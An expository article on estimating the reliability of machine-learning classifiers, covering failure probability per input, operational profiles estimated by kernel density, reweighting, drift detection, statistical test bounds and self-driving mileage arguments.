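# Reliability of machine-learning components: assessing it from generalisation and local robustness

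## What reliability means for a machine-learning component

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a component or system to do its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers express it as a number for relays, reactor protection systems and flight-control computers. Trained neural networks now do some comparable work, such as recognising pipelines for underwater robots or traffic signs for vehicles, and anyone who wants to rely on them needs a similar number. In 2021, researchers proposed estimating it from how well a model performs on new inputs and how stable its answers are when an input changes slightly, which people usually measure separately.

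Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a camera image, and return one label from a fixed list, for example "red" or "green" for a traffic light. Developers collect a training set of correctly labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. The developers keep other labelled examples out of training as a test set. The share of wrong answers on the test set is the held-out error, which measures generalisation, or how well the model performs on inputs it has not trained on.

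In a product, the classifier is one component among several. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, define the component as the trained model and the data pipeline that feeds it. The rest of the system acts on the output, so how much a wrong label matters depends on what the system does with it.

### The standard definition

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The entry is still a draft, but NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework for AI, uses nearly the same definition, taken from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723.

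"As required" makes reliability relative to a specification. Electropedia's slightly older entry, *reliability* (2014), has "perform a required function", which means much the same. A failure is any occasion on which the item does not meet its specification. A pump that must move ten litres a minute and moves nine has failed, even if it runs smoothly. Testers use a procedure called an oracle to decide whether a failure has occurred. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that a failure differs from a judgement that something failed, since an oracle can miss real failures and classify acceptable results as failures.

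The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. The IEC allows the period to be measured in operating cycles or distance run as well as clock time, provided that the unit is clear. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives two targets that show why the choice of unit matters. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must respond. Flight-control software runs continuously, so its target is a rate, on the order of one failure per billion flight hours.

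Reliability is also a measure, which Electropedia's *reliability* entry defines as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, usually assuming that the item works at the start. Written as a function of time, R(t) is the probability that the item has not failed by time t.

### Why software that never wears out has a failure probability

Bearings wear and capacitors degrade, so it is natural to treat their failures as random. Software does not wear out, and *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes it as pure design, whose unreliability always comes from design faults. If a program fails once on a particular input, in a particular state, it will fail there every time until someone removes the fault, so it seems odd to assign a probability to the failure.

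Littlewood replies by separating the fault from the failures it causes. The fault is fixed, but the program receives a stream of inputs in use, and nobody can predict when the next one that triggers the fault will arrive. Nobody knows which inputs trigger it either, because the developers would repair the program if they knew. Probability is the ordinary way to express both the chance in which inputs arrive and the ignorance about the program.

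A trained classifier fits this description fairly well. Its parameters don't change after training, so the inputs it gets wrong form a fixed set. But that set is scattered through the space of all possible images, which is far too large to search.

The statistical view of software has critics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as program structure or the rate at which testers find defects, because no available method gives trustworthy results. It also cites a part of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, on how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by probabilistic testing. Both warnings are fair, but the first does not apply to running the finished program on realistic inputs and counting the failures. The main difficulty with that method is that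 a tester can run only a limited number of inputs.

It also follows that a program has no single reliability. Littlewood calls it a truism that the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another, although every site runs the same code.

### Why the number of faults is a poor guide

The classic evidence comes from Adams, who in 1984 analysed problem reports for nine large IBM software products. Adams sorted the faults by the average time each would take to appear in use. The mean was 60,000 months (5,000 years) for the slowest class and 19 months for the fastest.

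The table gives the figures for the first of the nine products, as Littlewood reproduces them, with the times converted to years. The last column is calculated from the other two, because a class's share of the failures is proportional to its share of the faults divided by its mean time.

| Mean time for one such fault to show itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
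| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The 5,000-year faults make up a third of the faults in this product but cause less than one failure in a hundred, so removing all of them would barely reduce the failures users see. The two fastest classes contain only 1.9% of the faults but cause about two-thirds of the failures. Zhao illustrates this with round numbers. Removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single five-year fault prevents 0.2.

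This also explains why debugging improves reliability less and less as it goes on. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to surface early, and those that remain are harder to find and make less difference when fixed. Littlewood reports data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

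The same caution applies to neural networks. Researchers have good methods for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to a given input that have the same true label but get a different answer from the model. A long list of them may help the people who retrain the model, but they can't estimate a failure rate from it without knowing how often such inputs occur in use.

### Carrying the definition over to a classifier

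For a classifier, the required function is to return the true label, and a failure is a misclassification. The stated conditions become the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component will receive in use. This distribution is itself hard to estimate. The period becomes a number of inputs.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, put this into one quantity, the probability of misclassification per input. They abbreviate it to pmi and write it λ:

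λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, and the integral runs over the whole input space. I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x, which describes how likely inputs like x are to come next. If the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum. λ is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the model misclassifies. Equivalently, it is the long-run proportion of wrong answers when each input is drawn independently from the profile.

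Suppose that a model for reading traffic signs errs on 0.05% of daytime images and 2% of night-time ones. A commuter whose car takes 90% of its images by day has

λ = 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00245.

For a night bus that takes only 20% of its images by day, the same sum gives 0.0161, more than six times as much, even though both vehicles use the same model with the same faults.

Dong and colleagues present λ as an extension of an older measure, the probability of failure on demand, which engineers use for equipment such as reactor protection systems. Zhao writes the older measure in the same form as λ, as a sum over all possible demands in which each demand's probability is multiplied by 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Under IEC 61508, however, the older measure counts only dangerous failures, whereas λ as defined above counts every wrong label. Also, a protection system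 can be checked against a written specification, while a classifier is usually checked against labels from human annotators, who make mistakes.

λ concerns a single input, so it is not yet a reliability in the sense of the definition, which needs a period. The chance that the model gets the next input right is 1 − λ. If the inputs are independent draws from one unchanging profile, and nobody alters the model in the meantime, the chance of getting the next two right is (1 − λ) × (1 − λ), and the chance of n right answers in a row is

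(1 − λ)ⁿ.

This is the classifier's counterpart of R(t), with inputs in place of hours.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time (λ = 0.001) has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, of processing n = 1,000 inputs without a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 63%, although the expected number of mistakes is only one. For small λ, the formula is very close to e^(−nλ), so the probability of no mistakes depends almost entirely on the product nλ. For a 99% chance of no mistakes over the same 1,000 inputs, λ would have to be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

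A thousand inputs may not be many. The object detector that Dong and colleagues fitted to a simulated underwater robot can process up to 100 frames a second, so it could get through a thousand in ten seconds. But consecutive frames look much alike, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. For raw video, the independence assumption therefore fails and the formula is at best a rough guide.

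### Accuracy, safety, security and robustness

Writers on AI do not always distinguish reliability from several related properties. In Electropedia, reliability is a core attribute of dependability, a broader property that may also include safety and security.

Accuracy is the measure closest to reliability. It is the share of right answers on a set of labelled examples, normally the test set. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that ordinary accuracy testing already estimates λ, but assumes that the test set represents operation. Often it does not, because developers tend to collect data in balanced proportions. They want the model to do well on every category and may not know how customers will use it. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would put the sign-reading model's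 error at 0.01025, which is about four times too high for the commuter and over a third too low for the night bus.

Safety concerns the harm that errors cause. Dong and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light classifier, where labelling a red light green may kill someone, while labelling a green light red makes the car stop for no reason. Both errors add to λ in the same way, so two models with equal λ could differ enormously in how dangerous they are. An assessor can deal with this without changing the mathematics, by defining failure as "red labelled green" and estimating the probability of that error alone. But deciding which errors are the dangerous ones requires an analysis of the whole vehicle.

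Security is protection against people who intend to do damage. NIST lists model theft among the common security concerns. Stealing a copy of a classifier is a serious security breach, but it does not affect how well the original labels images. Security and reliability overlap when an attacker feeds inputs to the model. Even then, λ may be of little help, because it weights each input by how often it occurs in expected use, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails.

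Robustness, loosely, means that the model's answer does not change when the input changes a little, though precise definitions differ. Dong and colleagues show that it cannot stand in for reliability with the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image. This classifier is perfectly robust, because no disturbance will ever change its answer, but it is wrong on every image that does not show a dog. Robustness supports a claim of reliability only if the unchanging answer is also correct. Conversely, a model might change its answer under a contrived pattern of pixels that no camera would ever produce. This is a defect of robustness, but it has practically no effect on λ.

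### Separate attributes or one quantity?

Software engineers usually keep lists of quality attributes so that customers can set a requirement for each and developers can test it. To make such a list for machine-learning components, Lewis and colleagues extracted 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, then merged and sorted them to get 30. Reliability and robustness are separate items, next to each other in the list. A component is reliable if it performs its functions without failure "under normal operation", and robust if it stays correct "under specified fault modes or conditions". Functional correctness, which includes accuracy, is a third item in another category. Their definition of reliability doesn't specify a period, which is needed to calculate a figure like the 0.37 above.

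They also surveyed 22 practitioners, who rated reliability, functional correctness and robustness among the five most important attributes. But when asked what people test or should test, the practitioners named accuracy and related measures of predictive quality far more often than anything else, in about 19% of their answers.

Other bodies define these terms differently. ISO/IEC (2024), a technical specification on the quality of AI systems, treats robustness as part of reliability, alongside properties such as availability and fault tolerance. The definition that NIST takes from TS 5723 treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as two names for the same property, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. Readers therefore have to check how each document uses the terms.

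Separate items are convenient for writing contracts but less so for estimating a single failure probability, because normal operation is hard to separate from "specified conditions". Sensor noise, a smudge on the lens and a change in the light are all part of normal operation, so a classifier's failures under them belong in λ, whatever heading the test report puts them under.

Zhao and colleagues join the two properties in what they call a conceptualised equation, where DL stands for deep learning:

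DL reliability = generalisability × robustness

Assessing reliability from generalisation and local robustness means asking how the model does on a new data point, given the operational profile, and on the inputs immediately around that point. Dong and colleagues later apply the product of generalisation and robustness to pmi itself. That cannot be right as it stands, since pmi is an error rate and falls as a model improves. The product would have to describe something like 1 − λ.

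Even then, it is not obvious that the two factors should be multiplied. By definition, λ already covers every input the component may meet, including slightly disturbed ones. If generalisability means the chance of a right answer on an input from the operational profile, it equals 1 − λ, and multiplying it by robustness counts the same errors twice. The equation makes more sense if generalisability means something narrower, such as performance on the limited number of labelled points, and robustness tests cover the space around them. Zhao and colleagues describe their method in roughly this way, as enlarging the test set with new cases around the original ones. The method's value then depends on whether the extra cases provide information about λ that the same effort on ordinary test data would not.

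## Estimating which inputs will occur in operation

To calculate λ, an assessor needs Op(x), the distribution of inputs in operation. The assessor has to estimate it from records of past use, or from informed guesses if there are no records. Software engineers have done this since the 1980s for programs with a manageable list of functions. An image classifier has no such list, which makes the estimate much harder.

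### Profiles for conventional software

The operational profile comes from John Musa at AT&T Bell Labs. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces it to a 1987 book that aimed to make testing realistic enough for the measured reliability to reflect real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, adds that projects often run out of time, and if testers have followed the profile until then, the most-used functions will have been tested most.

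Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, describe how to build a profile. The engineers list everyone and everything that can start an operation, including users, administrators, other systems and the program itself. They then list the operations that each can start, and ask experts to check the list. They get the rate at which each operation occurs from system logs, earlier releases or business data, or estimate it if none of these exist. Dividing each rate by the total gives that operation's probability. A typical profile has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each adds about half an hour of staff time.

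*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a complete example, adapted from a real AT&T project, for a service that forwards a subscriber's phone calls.

| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 |
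| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

The first seven operations account for 99% of use. Fax calls make up 15% of it, so the testers gave them 15% of the test cases. Recovery from a hardware failure accounts for only about one in a million operations, so a purely proportional plan would almost never test it. Musa therefore also considers how critical each operation is when allocating tests.

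### Kernel density estimation

A classifier does one thing, so its profile in Musa's sense would have a single line, "label an image", with probability 1. Only the image varies. An assessor can sort images into broad types such as day and night, but each type still contains both easy and hard images. Zhao and colleagues work with much smaller regions of the input space, most of which contain no recorded image, so counting images per region would be of little use. They need a density, a function defined at every point, whose integral over a region is the probability that the next input falls there.

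They estimate it by kernel density estimation (KDE), a standard statistical technique that puts a smooth bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps. The inputs don't need labels, which saves a lot of work. For n recorded values X₁, …, Xₙ on a single scale, the estimate is

Ôp(x) = (1 / nh) × Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) / h).

The kernel K sets the shape of the bump, and the area under it is 1. A common choice is the Gaussian bell curve, K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π). The bandwidth h sets the width of the bump.

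Suppose images differed only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and five recorded images had brightness 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 1, the bumps at 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.242, 0.399 and 0.242 at x = 3, and the other two contribute practically nothing. The sum is 0.883, and dividing by five gives a density of 0.177. The probability that the next image has a brightness between 2.95 and 3.05 is this density times the width of the interval, or about 0.018. At 5.5, in the gap between the recorded images, the density is still 0.059.

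The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With h = 0.25, the density at 3 rises to 0.32 and the density at 5.5 falls almost to zero, so the estimate implies that brightnesses near 5.5 almost never occur, when the only evidence is a gap among five data points. A very large h makes all brightnesses look about equally likely. A common way to choose h is cross-validation, which fits the density to part of the data with several bandwidths and keeps the one that gives the rest of the data the highest density. Zhao and colleagues chose h = 0.2 this way for their running example, an artificial set of points in a unit square.

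When each input has d measurements, the divisor becomes nhᵈ. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. both print the one-dimensional formula, although the running example has two dimensions. Dividing by 0.2 rather than 0.2² would make every density five times too small, so any reimplementation needs the general form.

The estimate would have come out differently with another sample, and the bootstrap measures by how much. The assessor draws n points from the dataset at random with replacement, so that some points appear twice and others not at all, and fits a new density to them. After B repetitions, the variance at x is

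σ̂²(x) = Σ_b (Ôp_b(x) − μ(x))² / (B − 1),

where Ôp_b is the density from repetition b and μ(x) is the mean of all B values. The bootstrap covers only the luck of the draw. If the bandwidth is too wide or the data come from the wrong place, every repetition has the same fault and the variance can still be small.

The last step converts the density into a probability for each small region, or cell. The exact probability is the integral of the density over the cell, but because the cells are small and equal in size, Zhao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the density at the cell's centre by the cell's volume. They multiply the variance by the volume squared. Their square is divided into 250 × 250 cells, each with sides of 0.004 and an area of 0.000016, so a cell with a density of 2 at its centre has a probability of 0.000032.

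The bandwidth in this example is 50 times the side of a cell, so the fitted profile barely changes from one cell to the next. The fine grid may help locate the model's errors, but it adds almost no detail to the profile. A Gaussian bump near the edge of the square also puts part of its probability outside, where no input can occur. With evenly spread points, about 29% of the total probability would fall outside the square, and most of that loss would come from cells near the edges. The published formulas contain no correction for this.

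### Compressing images before fitting the density

An image in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Splitting each dimension in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits, and almost all of the cells would be empty.

KDE cannot fill gaps on that scale. For smooth densities and the best choice of bandwidth, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, eight times as much in eight dimensions, and 2¹⁹⁷ times as much in MNIST's 784. The bandwidth also becomes a matrix, with 307,720 separate entries for MNIST. Dong and colleagues point to faster algorithms for KDE in many dimensions, but these don't reduce the amount of data needed.

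Their remedy is to work with features, such as the shape of an object, because an image's label depends more on these than on individual pixels. They train a variational auto-encoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which the encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. They train the networks to rebuild images accurately and to keep the codes in a compact, smoothly filled region. Dong and colleagues then fit the KDE to the codes. They decode a code into a "clean" image, weight the image by the density of its code, and test the classifier on small disturbances of that image. They used eight numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For their simulated underwater robot, they reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to eight.

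That much compression loses information. The rebuilt underwater images keep the main features of the objects but blur the background, which Dong and colleagues regard as less important. That is probably true for telling a pipe from an oil barrel, but a cluttered background may cause a model to fail, and if the codes don't record clutter, the profile can't show how often it occurs.

The decoder can stretch some parts of the code space and squeeze others, so equal volumes of codes may correspond to very different ranges of images. The decoded images also form an eight-dimensional surface in pixel space, and real photographs mostly lie off it because they contain grain and noise. The fitted densities are therefore better treated as relative weights for a sample of images than as probabilities of regions in pixel space. Zhao and colleagues note that compression also does not reduce the number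 of cells to test, because robustness concerns changes to the pixels.

### When the data do not match operation

The method so far assumes that the recorded inputs are a random sample of real use. If an assessor fits the density to a training set with equal numbers of each class, the profile will reproduce that balance, however well the KDE works. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption may not hold, and suggest building a separate "operational dataset" from the records of similar products, simulations, generative models and expert judgement. They expect this to be easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded road tests.

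If only the proportions are wrong, reweighting can correct them. Suppose that a test set contains two classes in equal numbers, and that the model errs on 1% of the first class and 10% of the second. In operation, 95% of inputs belong to the first class and 5% to the second. Then

error on the test set = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

error in operation = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

The assessor gets the second figure from the same test results by giving each image of the common class a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each image of the rare class a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The same method works for densities, where the weight of a test input x is Op(x) divided by the density of the test set at x. Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 1,000 test images split evenly between the classes, the standard error of the 1.45% is about 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.38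 for 1,000 images drawn from operation. Precision falls further when a few images have very large weights.

Reweighting by class assumes that the test images of each class resemble those in use. If all the test photographs of the rare class were taken on sunny days, the 10% error rate may be wrong for the images met in use, and reweighting the classes won't correct it. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of input that the test set lacks, since there are no test results for them to weight.

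In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers an aircraft braking system that detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing. Because the distribution of inputs in operation may not be exactly known, Pai requires test data from a representative distribution. Pai calculates that with at least 26,393 independent samples, the measured error will be within 0.012 of the true error with a probability of at least 99.9%. This calculation accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for test images from airports that don't represent those where the system will operate.

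### Uncertainty about the profile

The 95/5 split in the example would be an estimate. If p is the share of the rare class, the error in operation is 1% + 9% × p, so a share between 2% and 15% gives an error between 1.18% and 2.35%. This uncertainty matters here only because the model does worse on one class than on the other, since any split would give the same λ if the error rates were equal. An assessor with limited time should therefore concentrate on estimating the frequency of inputs that the model handles unusually badly.

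Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, do a similar calculation for whole software systems. They use a Markov model, in which the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and work out how uncertainty about those probabilities carries over to the predicted reliability.

Testers usually assess reliability for one operational profile. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) deals with web services whose real profile differs from the tested one or keeps changing. Its technique needs information about partitions of the input space. This information is valuable because, as in the two-class example, an assessor who knows the error rate for each class can easily recalculate λ for any new split between them.

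Someone who knows only the overall 5.5% can't do that. Since no class is more than 1.9 times as common in operation as in the test set, λ is at most 1.9 × 5.5% = 10.45%, but this is seven times the actual figure. Dong and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Bishop and Povyakalo that derives a conservative confidence bound on the probability of failure on demand for systems whose operational and test profiles differ. Such a bound may be too loose to support a demanding target.

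### Detecting drift

An accurate profile can go out of date. Wohlin gives new services and changes in users' behaviour as reasons to certify a program's reliability again, and outlines a way to do so without retesting for every possible change. The method uses estimates of how many faults the program contains and measurements from the original usage testing. A classifier's inputs might change with the season or when a camera is replaced.

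Dong and colleagues suggest continuously updating the KDE from the stream of inputs and using a change-point detector in case the profile changes suddenly. Such a detector compares recent inputs with what the profile predicts and raises an alarm when the accumulated difference passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

The model's own answers can signal a change in how often each class occurs, and they require no labelling. In the two-class example, the model should assign 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45% of inputs to the rare class, or about 55 in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it assigns 80 out of 1,000, the excess is 3.5 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation requires independent inputs, so it does not apply to consecutive video frames. If the error rates have not changed, the true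 share of the rare class is now (8% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 7.9%, and λ has risen from 1.45% to 1.7%.

The error rates may have changed instead. Suppose the rare class still makes up 5% of images, but fog makes the model mistake more images of the common class for the rare one. The model would again assign 80 images in 1,000 to the rare class, but λ would now be 4%. To find out which has happened, someone has to label a sample of recent images.

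Monitoring systems for web software can often record whether a request succeeded. *Testing microservice architectures for operational reliability* (Pietrantuono, Russo and Guerriero, 2020) uses such records, and data on how much customers use each service, to choose tests while the application is running. A classifier in a vehicle usually gets no such feedback on whether its labels are correct.

### Inputs outside the profile

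Some inputs will resemble nothing in the records. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so KDE gives these inputs a tiny positive density, but its size depends on the kernel's shape and hardly at all on evidence. Compression can hide them entirely, because the encoder gives every image a code and may place a strange image in the middle of a familiar group, where the density is high.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next image will show a new kind of scene. The assessor sorts the recorded images into kinds of scene, counts the kinds that occur exactly once, and divides by the number of images. If 12 kinds occur once among 1,000 images, the chance that the next image is of a new kind is about 1.2%. A cautious assessor could assume that the model fails on every image of a new kind, which would raise the 1.45% in the example to about 2.6%. The estimate works only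 while the future resembles the period of recording, and it depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenes.

Engineers also exclude inputs by assumption. To keep the braking example simple, Pai assumes that the camera works normally and that the scene contains no other sign or object that the detector could mistake for a "No Entry" sign. Airports are full of signs, so a failure probability calculated this way covers only part of what the aircraft's camera will see. Anyone using it for a real aircraft would first have to show that confusing scenes don't occur, or add them to the profile with their own frequency and error rate.

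## Estimating the failure rate from test results alone

The most direct way to estimate λ is to run the model on independent, labelled inputs from the operational profile and count its mistakes. If it makes k mistakes in n tests, the estimate is k/n. Each test has probability λ of producing a mistake, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages λ over many repetitions. The method works for any model and uses no evidence about robustness. If the mix of inputs differs from the profile, the tester has to reweight the results.

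### Confidence intervals

Any one estimate may be off by luck. The probability of exactly k mistakes in n independent tests follows the binomial distribution,

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × λᵏ (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and the standard error of k/n is √(λ(1 − λ)/n). A common 95% confidence interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with k/n in place of the unknown λ. For 12 mistakes in 1,000 tests, it runs from 0.53% to 1.87%.

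This approximation is poor when mistakes are rare, and when there are none the interval has zero width. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids this problem. Its upper end is the value of λ at which the probability of 12 or fewer mistakes is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of 12 or more is 2.5%. With 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.62% to 2.09%, so the upper end is more than three times the lower.

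The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures seen, not the number of tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. If λ is 0.001, a tester needs about 96,000 labelled inputs to see that many.

### Tests without a failure

Showing that λ is below some limit takes fewer tests than measuring it. A model gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. If that probability would be under 5% at λ = 0.001, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Setting (1 − λ)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

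n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − λ).

An assessor needs 2,995 failure-free tests to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below 0.001, and 29,956 to claim that it is below 0.0001. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the bound. For the 0.001 bound, allowing one failure raises the number of tests to 4,742, and allowing two raises it to 6,294.

Requiring this many tests without a mistake protects the user against a bad model, but it also rejects many good ones. A model with λ = 0.0005, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To have a 90% chance, it would need a λ of about 0.000035, which is 1/28 of the target.

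After a mistake, the developers will want to retrain the model and try again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the program may become. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failure. This concern is stronger for a neural network, since retraining can change every parameter. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If developers submit five models in turn, each with a λ of exactly 0.001 and a fresh set of tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass every test.

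### The limit on very high claims

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, the standard's most demanding safety level. At that level, the probability of a dangerous failure on demand must be below 0.0001, and about 30,000 failure-free tests would be enough to show this. Other targets are far too strict to verify by testing. By the same formula, with hours in place of tests, flight-control software would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine, to show that it meets its target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

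They looked for other evidence that could fill the gap, such as a good development process, formal proof or backup versions of the program, and concluded that none of it was strong enough. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so we can't multiply their failure probabilities and conclude that two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs probably have the same problem. One response is to rely less on software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, and any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

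In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They deny having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ in their 1993 paper, though later writers often credited it with one. Faster computers had already moved the limit by making very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the test oracle is correct. For a classifier, the oracle is the set of labels. If annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 mistakes in 29,956 tests. Someone can recheck the apparent mistakes, but this won't reveal images where a model's wrong answer matches a wrong label.

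Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect call such numerical claims a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. They reply that when a calculation shows little ground for confidence, it is useful to know that before deployment. This seems right, at least when the alternative is a checklist of good practices whose effect on failure rates nobody has measured.

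### Driving miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of tests and using the 2013 failure rates of American drivers as the benchmark. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
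|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before selling the cars.

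Mileage has since grown much faster than that. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). It adds about 50 million a quarter, according to the headline of El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the total must have passed 275 million by the end of 2026. But the 275-million-mile requirement applies only to a record with no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. At 50 million a quarter, the 11 billion miles in the bottom row would take another 55 years.

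There is already plenty of data on injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Since that is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes, compared with the 1,026 expected of human drivers. A count of 185 has a margin of error of about 14%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

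The human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The human rate in the table is only 1.9 per million, and Waymo's rate is 33% lower than that. The two human rates probably cover different sets of crashes. Kalra and Paddock warn that many crashes go unreported, and their estimate including those is 3.82 per million, close to the newer study's figure. All these calculations also assume that the fleet stays the same, although developers keep updating its software.

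### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis, unlike a confidence interval, takes account of what the assessor knew before testing. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of λ, and multiplies each one by the probability of the test results given that value. The products, rescaled to total 1, form the posterior distribution.

Suppose the assessor considers all values of λ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n tests without a mistake, the expected λ is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.00033 for 2,995 tests. The chance that the next m answers will all be right is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Littlewood and Strigini get almost the same result for a system that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

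R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a one in eleven chance of running for another 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another popular way to express ignorance, would halve the expected λ, but a factor of two matters little when the evidence falls short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

A strong prior belief can justify a higher reliability claim than the tests alone support, but the claim then rests mainly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor requires a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, the assessor must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

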